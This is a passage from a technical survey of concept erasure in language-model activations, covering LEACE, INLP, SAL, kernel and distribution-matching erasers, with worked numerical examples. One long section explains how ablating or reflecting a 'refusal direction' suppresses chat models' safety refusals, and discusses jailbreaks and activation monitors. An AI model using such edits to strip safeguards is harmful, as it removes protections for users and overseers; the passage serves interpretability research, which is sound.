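Scrubbing is practical with LEACE because the eraser needs only means and covariances, which a program can update batch by batch. Storing the activations between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but running time then grows with the square of the number of layers. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) used the same layer-by-layer procedure to remove speakers' gender from speech-recognition models. INLP is unsuitable because, according to *LEACE*, using it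 at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

The guarantee covers only the activations that the erasers edit. In the language models that *LEACE* tested, each eraser edits the input to a layer just after normalisation. This input is a normalised copy of the residual stream, so erasing the concept from it leaves the concept in the stream, and every later layer needs its own eraser. A layer can also reconstruct the concept from its erased input and use it internally before the next eraser acts.

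### Part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

*LEACE* used scrubbing to test how much language models depend on part of speech. It tested three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. A separate program tagged the words by part of speech. The erasers were fitted on about 4 million tokens, and the models were tested on another 4 million.

The experiment used spectral attribute removal (SAL) as the comparison method. SAL finds directions with a singular value decomposition of the covariances between activations and labels, then removes them by orthogonal projection. The experiment removed all of these directions, as linear guardedness requires.

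The table gives the loss in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. A lower loss is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context.

| Model | Layers | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
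| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

A loss of 0.69 means LLaMA 7B gives each byte a typical probability of 62%. This probability falls to 30% after LEACE and 11% after SAL. Removing random directions has no visible effect on the LLaMA models.

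SAL makes part of speech look about two and a half times as important to LLaMA 7B as LEACE does, with an increase of 2.55 bits instead of 1.04. At the first layer, both methods delete the same information, but SAL damages the remaining information more because it ignores correlations between the entries of an activation. It also has no constant term, so it sets the deleted components to zero, while LEACE preserves the mean. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing alone could severely impair a model. The experiment does not separate the effect of zeroing from that of ignoring correlations.

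### What a loss above the frequency baseline implies

After LEACE, Pythia 12B has a loss of 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from word frequencies alone. A predictor with no information about the context could still score 2.66 if it had adapted to working without it, so missing information cannot explain the whole increase. At least 0.54 bits must come from confidently wrong predictions, which occur because the layers are processing activations unlike those they were trained on.

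The true damage is probably much larger than 0.54 bits. The topic of a text and its previous words help to predict the next word, and a perfect eraser of part of speech would leave much of that information intact. Three of the four Pythia models exceed the frequency baseline after LEACE, and all seven models exceed it after SAL. The LLaMA models stay below it after LEACE, but their increase could still have causes other than losing part of speech.

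Damage that compounds from layer to layer could plausibly explain the extra harm from scrubbing, because LEACE minimises the average change at each layer but not the total change to the output. In BERT, erasing part of speech at a single layer had only a mild effect until layer 8. This contrast suggests compounding but doesn't prove it, because a later layer may restore a concept after a single erasure. Scrubbing prevents this, so some of the extra harm could come from removing part-of-speech information that the model uses.

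The number of layers alone does not explain how much the errors compound. In the LLaMA models, the increase in loss grows with depth, from 1.04 bits with 32 layers to 1.18 with 40 and 1.34 with 60. But among the Pythia models, the increase is smaller with 24 layers than with 12, and smaller with 36 than with 32. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, yet their losses rise by 1.04 and 2.93 bits respectively, so differences in design or training must matter a great deal.

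### Whether the random control is a fair match

The random control deletes as many directions at each layer as the rank of the covariance matrix, which is about 17 for part-of-speech tags. Like the random controls in BERT, it does not match the variance removed by erasing the concept. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random directions account for an average of 0.4% of an activation's squared length. The part-of-speech directions probably account for far more, though this amount was not reported.

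The control also differs from scrubbing in that it draws one random set of directions for each batch of text and deletes that same set at every layer. Scrubbing can delete a different set at each layer, up to 544 directions in total over 32 layers. The control therefore shows that removing a few arbitrary directions throughout the network is nearly harmless. Testing whether errors compound would also require measuring the damage from deleting new directions at each layer, which the control does not do.

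*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LEACE with random erasures matched for variance, though it erased concepts from only one layer of BERT at a time. It measured how much each erasure changed the distance between paired inputs that differ in little but the concept. Erasing negation with LEACE reduced this distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and 9.9% at layer 11, while the random erasures changed it by no more than 0.2% at either layer. LEACE's effect at these layers was therefore specific to negation and not a result of removing more variance. The same may hold for part of speech in LLaMA, but nobody has shown this for erasure at every layer.

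### Scrubbing in smaller networks

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) measured both how much of a concept remained after scrubbing and how much damage the scrubbing did. Kumon and Yanaka trained small networks, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or logical formulas. They then tested whether the networks relied on syntax to handle sentence structures missing from the training data.

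On one such structure, the full translation network was right 47.0% of the time, while a subnetwork made by switching off some of its weights was right 91.4% of the time. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries lowered the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only information about the boundaries that mattered for the new structure lowered accuracy less, so the subnetwork also had a way to answer that did not depend on those boundaries.

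To check whether any information about the removed concepts remained, the researchers trained linear probes on the final encoder layer. Nearly every probe failed to label even one test sentence entirely correctly. The highest score was 9.7% of sentences, after grammatical dependencies had been removed. This is a lenient test of erasure, because one wrong word counts as a failure for the whole sentence. If its errors were independent, a probe that labelled 60% of words correctly would get a ten-word sentence entirely right less than 1% of the time. The scores therefore do not establish that the probes were labelling words at chance.

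Damage to other information was small. Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear classifier to translate individual words from the same layer, a task that needs no syntax. For the full network, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries. The largest fall in any network was from 88.0% to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points across three runs. But the classifier was newly trained, so it could adapt to distortions that would disrupt the original network. The test also covered only three layers of scrubbing, far fewer than in LLaMA or Pythia.

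### Training with the eraser in place

*LEACE* suggests building scrubbing into training, so that a network learns to work without the concept. It leaves open whether the network would learn a nonlinear way around the erasers. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with a residual stream, placing one eraser between two ReLU layers. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it.

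When the eraser was fitted only once and training continued, the lower layer rebuilt the feature along a new direction within 100 steps, and a linear probe could read it perfectly. When the eraser was refitted every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt the feature linearly between refits. After 600 to 800 steps, its accuracy was within one percentage point of 79.2% even immediately after a new erasure. It was using the feature as well as before, in a form that the eraser could not remove.

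The network had stored the feature as a product with another feature. Suppose that a and b are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, where b is the unwanted feature. Then

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

A linear eraser can remove the term b but not ab, because ab averages zero for both values of b. The next layer also receives a, so it can recover b, since a × ab = b. Every ReLU layer that receives both features produces such products, even before training. Refitting the eraser created a training incentive to strengthen them.

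This works only with a nonlinear layer above the eraser. When Fel and colleagues removed the upper layer, so that a linear output read the erased activations directly, the network could not use the product and its accuracy fell to about 50%, well below the 60.8% achievable without the feature. Each time training rebuilt the feature, it used the direction that the output already relied on for the task, so the next refit also deleted part of the task information.

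## Ablating the refusal direction in chat models

Chat models learn during training to decline harmful requests, and researchers have looked for the part of the activations that controls this behaviour. Their main tool is directional ablation, which removes the same direction at every layer and token position, whereas concept scrubbing refits the eraser at each layer. Researchers usually judge the ablation by how often the model refuses, but a model can stop refusing while much of the information about refusal stays in its activations.

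### One direction at every layer

The refusal direction r is a difference in means, the average activation over a set of harmful prompts minus the average over a set of harmless ones, measured at one layer and scaled to length one. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, start from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that this one direction mediates refusal in chat models. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating r suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding r produced refusals of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues reported minimal effects on other capabilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the first demonstration used English prompts.

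The small side effects are easier to understand from what repeated deletion does when the direction never changes. A transformer layer adds its output f(x) to the residual stream x. Let P be the projection that deletes r. The stream after the next deletion is

P(Px + f(Px)) = Px + P f(Px)

because applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once. Each later deletion therefore removes only what the latest layer wrote along r, and the stream is short of one dimension however many layers the network has.

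Errors can still build up in the term f(Px) because each layer receives an altered input, and counting lost dimensions does not measure these errors.

### Where the guarantee holds

Deleting the refusal direction r is a mean projection. If an experimenter deletes r only at the layer and token position where it was measured, the two class means coincide there, and the label is linearly guarded on the prompts used to measure r. At another layer, the mean difference generally has a different direction. Deleting r there leaves 44% of the difference's length if its cosine with r is 0.9, and 87% if the cosine is 0.5. A new probe at that layer can use the remainder.

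Ablation at every layer can also break the guarantee at the original layer, because the experimenter measured r before deletions at earlier layers changed that layer's input.

One replication, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, used a separate mean difference for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that the ablation worked just as well when it skipped the layer that had supplied the original shared direction. This would be expected if neighbouring layers have similar directions, since the next deletion would remove most of what the skipped one would have removed.

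Directional ablation coincides with LEACE only under the conditions that *MidSteer* gives, mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, and activations in real models meet neither. Besides the distortion that comes from ignoring correlations, a nonzero mean adds a constant shift to every activation. The mean squared change from deleting r separates into two parts:

mean of (x · r)² = variance of x · r + (mean of x · r)²

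Suppose the component along r has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Setting it to zero produces a mean squared change of 4 + 64 = 68 in the activations. Setting it to its mean would remove the same information with a mean squared change of only 4.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Deleting a component treats zero as the value it would have if the concept were absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is often wrong, because typical activations can be far from the origin and most behaviours are present to some degree by default. They describe refusal as an affine function of the activation, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and measure it from a reference point. With the harmless average m as the reference, the corrected deletion is

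x′ = x − (x · r) r + (m · r) r

The last term is the same for every input, so it adds no information. Any difference in the model's behaviour must come from where the edit places the activations.

That difference was large in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that processes text through a running state instead of attention. Plain ablation made this model produce strings of unrelated characters and word fragments, while the corrected version produced readable text. Marshall and colleagues show this for only one prompt, but they also inspected the activations and found that ablation alone intervened too strongly in this model, unlike in Llama 2. For example, suppose the component averages 12 for harmless prompts and 15 for harmful ones. Setting it to zero moves even the harmless activations by 12, which is four times the gap between the groups.

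The same experiments provide some evidence about whether information about refusal remains after the edit. If an edit sets the component along r to the same value for every prompt, a model that relied only on that component would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, using another model to judge which answers were refusals. Their method brought the two refusal rates closer together than adding a multiple of r did, but refusal still depended partly on the prompt. They suggest that the estimated direction may be flawed, or that the deletion does not fully erase the information.

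In preliminary tests, replacing the projection with LEACE did not reduce this dependence and often made matters worse. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the two erasers have the same kernel when fitted on the same activations. The harm is harder to explain, because LEACE makes the smaller average change on the data used to fit it. One possible cause is error in the covariance matrix, which takes many more examples to estimate than a difference in means. If there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a regression can usually match the training labels perfectly by fitting noise. LEACE would then measure the concept along a direction that works on those prompts but carries over poorly to new ones.

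### Changing refusal without removing information

A change in how often a model refuses is weak evidence that an edit removed information from its activations. Adding the refusal direction r to every activation makes models refuse harmless requests, but it removes no information, because subtracting r restores the original activations.

Reflection is another edit that removes nothing. It reverses the sign of the component along a direction instead of setting it to zero:

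x′ = x − 2(x · v) v

Reflecting twice returns the original activation, so a linear probe retrained without a penalty on large weights is exactly as accurate after a reflection as before. *MidSteer* extends LEACE to reverse the sign of the covariance between activations and labels with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. This transformation is the ordinary reflection when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

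Rocchetti and Ferrara compared such edits on five open chat models. They trained INLP to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then either set the components along all of its directions to zero (nullspace projection) or reversed their signs (counterfactual flipping). Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as directional ablation with r. Nullspace projection was consistently weaker, even though it deleted more directions.

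A one-dimensional example shows why an edit that removes information may change behaviour less than one that keeps it. Suppose the component along v averages 5 for harmful prompts and −3 for harmless ones.

| Edit | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Linear information along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −3 | Present |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | Removed |
| Reflection | −5 | 3 | Present |
| Subtract 8 | −3 | −11 | Present |

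Projection sets the component to zero, so its effect depends on whether zero is above or below the threshold at which a later layer triggers a refusal. If the threshold is 1, the model refuses nothing after projection, and if it is −1, the model refuses everything. Reflection stops refusals of harmful prompts in both cases.

Rocchetti and Ferrara found that nullspace projection places activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moves them into the opposite cluster. They suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A simpler explanation, based on the argument of Marshall and colleagues, is that zero is an arbitrary point between the clusters. A projection that restored the harmless average would distinguish between these explanations, because it would remove the same information but place the activations among the harmless ones.

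Nullspace projection is weaker than directional ablation, more likely because of the additional directions it removes than because of the position of zero. Both edits set components to zero, so the position of zero cannot by itself explain the difference. Summarizing an earlier stage of the project, Rocchetti (2026) reports in *Removing refusal in LLMs* that INLP's first direction was close to the difference in means and that the others added more noise than signal. INLP deletes anything that helps separate the two sets of prompts, which may include topic or phrasing. Deleting those components could disturb the model without affecting refusal.

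The results with fewer directions are consistent with this explanation. When Rocchetti and Ferrara kept only the leading INLP directions, most of the suppression remained and perplexity stayed near its original level. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Using fewer directions especially helps with reflection, which moves each component twice as far as projection does and so makes the mean squared change four times as large.

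The comparison covers only small models, with between 1.8 and 8 billion parameters in the earlier summary. Flipping was much less reliable in that summary than in the later paper, so the results may be sensitive to INLP's settings. Rocchetti also notes that the experiments did not account for how deletions at earlier layers change the effect of later ones, a limitation that applies to every edit of this kind.

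### One refusal direction or several

The difference-in-means method cannot show that refusal has only one dimension, because two groups of prompts always have exactly one difference between their means, however complicated the representation is. With eleven kinds of harmful prompt and one harmless group, there could be eleven independent differences. The informative part of Arditi and colleagues' result is that deleting this one direction was enough to suppress refusal behaviour.

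*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) also supports the single-direction view. It compares the refusal direction with the main direction along which alignment training shifts a model's activations. The cosine between them was initially only 0.18 to 0.39, because a shift common to all prompts dominated the main direction. Subtracting this common shift raised the average cosine to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so even the agreement in Qwen is far from chance. But a cosine of 0.50 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the shift in Qwen may involve much besides the refusal direction.

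*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model it tested. A cone contains all sums of a few perpendicular basis directions with non-negative coefficients. The paper searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. It then drew 256 directions from each cone, ablated each one separately, and measured how often the model answered harmful requests.

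A cone of five dimensions does not have to mean five mechanisms. Suppose a harmful prompt has a component of 2 along each of five perpendicular directions, and a later layer triggers a refusal when their sum is above 9. The sum is 10. Take any direction v of length one in the cone, and let s be the sum of its five coefficients. The activation's component along v is 2s, so deleting v lowers the sum by 2s × s, to

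10 − 2s²

If no coefficient is negative, s is at least 1, so the sum falls to 8 or less and the refusal stops. Every direction in the cone therefore passes the test, even though the network uses only one weighted sum. Ablating a single basis direction leaves four of the five components unchanged, so a probe could still find them easily. If some coefficients were negative, s could be zero and the ablation would have no effect, which is a reason to restrict the search to a cone.

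Perpendicular directions are therefore not necessarily independent mechanisms. *Minionese* attributes a similar point to the work on cones: identifying distinct mechanisms requires accounting for both linear and nonlinear effects.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into eleven categories by reason and computed a direction for each. The directions were distinct, but those for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals caused by a missing capability or an underspecified request. Still, steering a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing more of what it should refuse and refusing too much. Several refusal components remained after ablation.

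The paper explains this pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It reports a core of refusal features shared across categories, plus category-specific features that shape the style of the refusal. This structure is compatible with both sides of the debate.

For example, suppose each category's mean difference is the sum of a shared part of length 4 and a specific part of length 3, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. Each difference then has length 5, and any two have a cosine of 16/25, or 0.64, so they are clearly distinct. Averaging over eleven categories shrinks the specific parts, so the average has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared part. If a model's decision to refuse depends on the shared part, deleting the average direction will nearly eliminate refusal in every category. Yet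 each category keeps 57% of the length of its mean difference, and a probe could use what remains to recognise the kind of request.

The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers trained the model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) subtracts the average harmless activation from the activation for each harmful prompt. The mean of these differences is the usual refusal direction, but the difference for an individual prompt can point in another direction. The paper reports that training with more diverse refusal prefixes (the opening words of a refusal) can spread the differences over more dimensions and make ablating the mean direction less effective.

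Its measure of spread is the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the differences divided by the squared length along the direction that accounts for the most. If that direction accounts for 90% of the total, the stable rank is 1.1, and deleting the direction leaves 10% of the squared length. If it accounts for 40%, the stable rank is 2.5, and deleting it leaves 60%. A finding of one dominant direction may therefore reflect uniform training examples more than a general property of language models.

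### Harmfulness and refusal

The labels used to compute r record whether each prompt is harmful, not whether the model refuses it. If a model refuses almost every harmful prompt and answers almost every harmless one, labeling the prompts by refusal would give nearly the same two groups, so we cannot tell from a difference in means whether r represents the harmfulness of the request or the model's refusal.

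*Minionese* describes 2025 work in which Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Their interventions indicated that the two directions belong to separate mechanisms. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) removed the refusal, but the activations still marked the request as harmful.

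Separating the two takes prompts on which they come apart. Suppose a harmful request adds (3, 0) to the activation and a refusal adds (0, 4). If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the sample, the class means differ by (3, 4), and r is (0.6, 0.8). Deleting r gives these results:

| Prompt | Before | After deleting r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, refused | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
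| Harmful, answered after a jailbreak | (3, 0) | (1.92, −1.44) |
| Harmless, refused by mistake | (0, 4) | (−1.92, 1.44) |

After the deletion, the activations in the first two rows, which match the prompts used to measure r, are identical, so no probe can separate them. They are identical only because what remains of the harmfulness component cancels what remains of the refusal component. The jailbroken prompt has no refusal component, so its activation stays 2.4 away from that of a harmless prompt, and a probe trained on a mixture of such prompts could still detect harmfulness. An audit that used only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts would miss this.

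Directional ablation can thus meet the behavioural standard for removal without meeting the linear one. A classifier that monitors activations for harmful requests might still work after the model no longer tends to refuse them. This would depend on the angle between the classifier's direction and r, and on whether its training data included harmful requests that the model answered or harmless ones that it refused.

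### Safety refusal and epistemic abstention

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is ambiguous or beyond their knowledge. Researchers can test whether this behaviour, called epistemic abstention, shares a mechanism with safety refusal by using cross-ablation, in which they delete the direction for one behaviour and measure the other, then do the reverse. If the two share a mechanism, each deletion should weaken both.

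The eleven-category study suggests that the directions for different kinds of refusal partly overlap. The directions for refusals caused by missing capabilities or underspecified requests were further from the safety group, which is evidence against a single universal direction. But the common core of features and the shared trade-off under steering suggest that the directions are not fully separate.

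Cross-ablation can affect two behaviours unequally even though the overlap between their directions is symmetrical. Suppose the directions have a cosine of 0.6, and the model reads each behaviour along its own direction. Deleting one direction then lowers the other behaviour's score by 0.6², or 36%. If the safety score starts at 10, the abstention score starts at 5, and each behaviour needs a score of at least 4, then deleting the abstention direction leaves a safety score of 6.4, and the safety refusals continue. Deleting the safety direction leaves an abstention score of 3.2, and the model starts answering questions it would have declined. The results differ because the safety score started further above the threshold, so they do not show that one behaviour depends on the other.

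The choice of prompts can also make two directions appear to overlap when the model's own directions do not. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies abstention over ambiguity, knowledge limits and safety, points out that earlier work on refusal took its two groups of prompts from separate datasets. Any other difference between the datasets, such as length or phrasing, then enters the difference in means. Suppose the true directions for safety refusal and abstention are perpendicular, and each contributes a difference of length 4. If both comparisons use the same set of ordinary questions, and the style of those questions adds the same difference of length 3 to each, perpendicular to both true directions, the measured directions have a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36. Because of this difference in style, deleting one measured direction would also affect any probe or layer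 that reads the other.

The paper's remedy is to build pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should cause the model to abstain. A pair for knowledge limits might be "Who won the 2014 World Cup?" and "Who won the 2094 World Cup?" This cancels most differences in style, but differences that come with the phrase itself remain, since a date far in the future is unusual in text whether or not a question about it has an answer. Matched pairs for both behaviours would make a cross-ablation easier to interpret. A random-projection control matched for variance would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

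## What nonlinear classifiers recover after linear erasure

Linear erasers leave information about a concept that a small neural network can still recover. For example, after INLP or mean projection was used to remove gender from GloVe vectors, a neural network predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. Since 2022, researchers have built erasers meant to stop nonlinear classifiers too, but these often reduce task performance more. How well they seem to work depends heavily on the classifier used to test them.

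### When equal class means are enough

Full erasure requires the erased activations to be statistically independent of the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, put this standard and linear guardedness on one scale. They choose a family of classifiers and calculate

information = (loss of the best constant guess) − (loss of the best classifier in the family)

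using logarithmic loss. If the family contains every possible classifier, the result is the mutual information, which is zero only under independence. If it contains only linear classifiers, zero means linear guardedness.

If the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix S, equalising the class means with an affine eraser makes the erased activations independent of the class. The eraser r(x) = Px + b turns each class into another normal distribution, with covariance PSPᵀ. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, so once the means are equal, the classes have identical distributions. The example that compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE used normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix.

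Real activations rarely fit these assumptions. If the classes differ in spread, a classifier can use the distance from the mean, as a later ReLU layer does. Even if the variances are equal, a classifier can sometimes separate the classes. Suppose a value is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one class. In the other class, it is 0 half the time, and otherwise −1.41 or 1.41 with equal probability. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the distance from zero identifies the class every time.

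Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the activations of 13 language models. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network beat the majority-class rate by an average of 18.6 points across the 39 combinations of concept and model. When they also projected out two leading directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differed, this excess fell to 8.9 points. So differences in spread along those two directions accounted for about half of what LEACE had left. The rest could come from spread in other directions or from the shape of the distributions.

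### The softmax leak

Linear guardedness can be insufficient even if everyone downstream uses only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear output layer can recover a linearly erased concept when it chooses between more than two classes. Earlier work on INLP had assumed that it could not.

Suppose activations form four equal groups at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is present only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded in the *LEACE* sense. A straight line can still classify three of the four groups correctly by separating one group from the others, but no straight line can classify all four correctly.

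We can now train a four-class linear classifier to predict the group, with one weight vector pointing at each group. At (1, 1), the four scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10. The first and third probabilities add up to 0.79 where the concept is present and 0.21 where it is absent. A second linear classifier can add these two probabilities, threshold the sum at 0.5, and recover the concept perfectly.

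A linear classifier could not have recovered the concept from the scores alone, because they are weighted sums of the activation's entries. The softmax made this possible by adding a nonlinear step. Processing an activation can make more information available to linear classifiers, but it can never increase the activation's mutual information with a concept. If the activation were fully independent of the concept, no amount of processing could recover it.

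Erasure is safer when there are only two output classes. The predicted label then depends only on which side of a single hyperplane the activation falls, so the label can't predict the concept better than that hyperplane does. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if such hyperplanes reveal almost nothing about the concept, neither does the label.

If the two concept values are equally common and no linear classifier, whatever its direction or threshold, beats 50% accuracy, then every flat boundary puts the same fraction of each class on a given side. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two class distributions are then identical, so the activation is independent of the concept. This is a much stricter condition than equal class means. A probe that scores 50% does not establish it, because the probe tests only the boundary that training found.

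When only the groups' means are equal, even a two-class model's probabilities can leak information about the erased concept. In the earlier example, three women score 0, 0 and 3 and three men score 1, 1 and 1, so both groups average 1. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities that average 0.65 for the women and 0.73 for the men.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether they could still recover gender from BERT activations of biographies after RLACE had linearly erased it. They trained two linear classifiers together, with a softmax between them, to predict gender. When the first classifier had only four to eight output labels, the second could predict gender almost perfectly from the first's top label alone.

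This pair of classifiers is in effect a small neural network, so its success is unsurprising. It proves that labels can leak gender, but the experimenters had optimised these labels to do so. In tests on pairs of professions, the labels of an ordinary profession classifier leaked much less than labels optimised for gender. The multiclass results cover only optimised labels, so they do not show how much a normal classifier for 28 professions would reveal. But a language model's output layer ends in a softmax over thousands of tokens, so these results do undermine the general argument that the layer cannot use a linearly erased concept.

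### Damping a direction deletes nothing

Some edits shrink a component instead of setting it to zero. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, study a filter of this kind, the complement of a conceptor. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to the covariance of activations that show a trait, and its complement shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. Along a direction with variance λ, the complement multiplies the deviation from the mean by

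1/(1 + α²λ)

where α is a setting called the aperture. With λ = 100 and α = 0.2, the factor is 0.2. A new probe can undo this by making its weight along that direction five times as large. The factor can be small but never zero, so the filter is invertible, and any linear score of the original activation is also a linear score of the filtered one.

Razdan and Balamurugan tested this on three chat models and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. The probe predicted whether the model had been instructed to show the trait or its opposite. The table below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

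| Edit | Balanced accuracy of a new probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 0.928 |
| Conceptor complement | 89.3% | 0.928 |
| LEACE, one direction | 66.3% | 0.730 |
| One random direction deleted | 89.3% | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 66.9% | 0.752 |
| 20 random directions deleted | 89.1% | 0.927 |

After erasure with LEACE or INLP, classifier accuracy on new data stayed well above 50%. This is probably due to sampling error, since only 120 examples were available to fit each eraser.

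The identical scores in the first two rows are weak evidence on their own, because the filter hardly changed the activations. The algebra is stronger evidence because it applies to any amount of damping. In practice, a penalty on large weights, or later noise or rounding, can still keep a probe from detecting a strongly damped component.

Invertible nonlinear maps leave mutual information unchanged too. Saillenfest and Lemberger raise this objection to FaRM and KRaM, two earlier nonlinear erasers. Both use neural networks that are invertible in principle and become nearly non-invertible only through training.

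### Kernel erasure and its failure to transfer

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt at nonlinear erasure, used kernels to apply a linear eraser to nonlinear features. A kernel here is a similarity function that equals a dot product between two lists of features, and is unrelated to the kernel of an eraser. For activations with two entries, one such kernel corresponds to six features: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. In the example with four groups, x₁x₂ is 1 where the concept is present and −1 where it is absent, so deleting that feature would hide the concept from a linear classifier on the features.

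The method solves the RLACE game in the feature space and deletes one direction from it. The resulting features must then be mapped back to ordinary activations, but an exact match may not exist. For example, no activation has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a product x₁x₂ of 0. The method therefore trains a separate neural network to produce activations whose features are as close as possible to the erased ones.

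One experiment removed gender from GloVe vectors using kernel-based erasure, then tested whether several classifiers could still predict it. Before erasure, every classifier scored above 99%. After erasure, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser scored between 49% and 75% on average, depending on the kernel. The protection mostly did not transfer to other classifiers. A polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97%, whichever kernel the eraser had used.

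Erasure did little damage to other information. The word vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on BERT representations of biographies, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. A simple neural network could still recover gender from the word vectors, so the small drop on SimLex-999 does not show that the erasure was efficient.

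Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that the failure occurs because linear erasure in a feature space stops only linear attackers in that space. An attacker can still combine the features nonlinearly. Linear erasure in the feature space would give full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian, the same condition that applies to ordinary linear erasure.

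### Matching whole distributions

A more direct approach is to make the classes' entire distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger do this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

(average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between classes)

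Similarity here decreases with distance, following a bell curve. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With this measure of similarity, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are the same.

In practice, minimising the MMD tends to leave some difference between the class means. The better version of LEOPARD therefore starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE, which removes that difference, and then searches the remaining dimensions. On BERT biographies, plain LEOPARD had to cut the activations to 10 dimensions to lower gender accuracy to 58.8%. With LEACE first, accuracy fell to 54.1%, close to the majority-class rate of 53.5%, with 50 dimensions kept.

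The attackers were newly trained neural networks, and their results were averaged over five runs. On GloVe, LEOPARD kept 125 of 300 dimensions and reduced gender accuracy to 51.8%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings on WordSim-353 fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Gender was harder to erase from the biographies, where keeping 150 of 768 dimensions left gender accuracy at 55.9% and lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered profession accuracy to 54.1%.

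LEOPARD's projection is linear, so it has to delete every dimension in which the concept leaves a nonlinear trace. Much of the loss in profession accuracy could simply come from losing over 600 dimensions. On tweets, FaRM and KRaM reduced accuracy at predicting the author's race, inferred from dialect, from 88.0% to 53.7%, while LEOPARD with 15 dimensions reduced it to 57.2%. FaRM and KRaM also kept sentiment accuracy higher, at 73.9% compared with 70.2% for LEOPARD.

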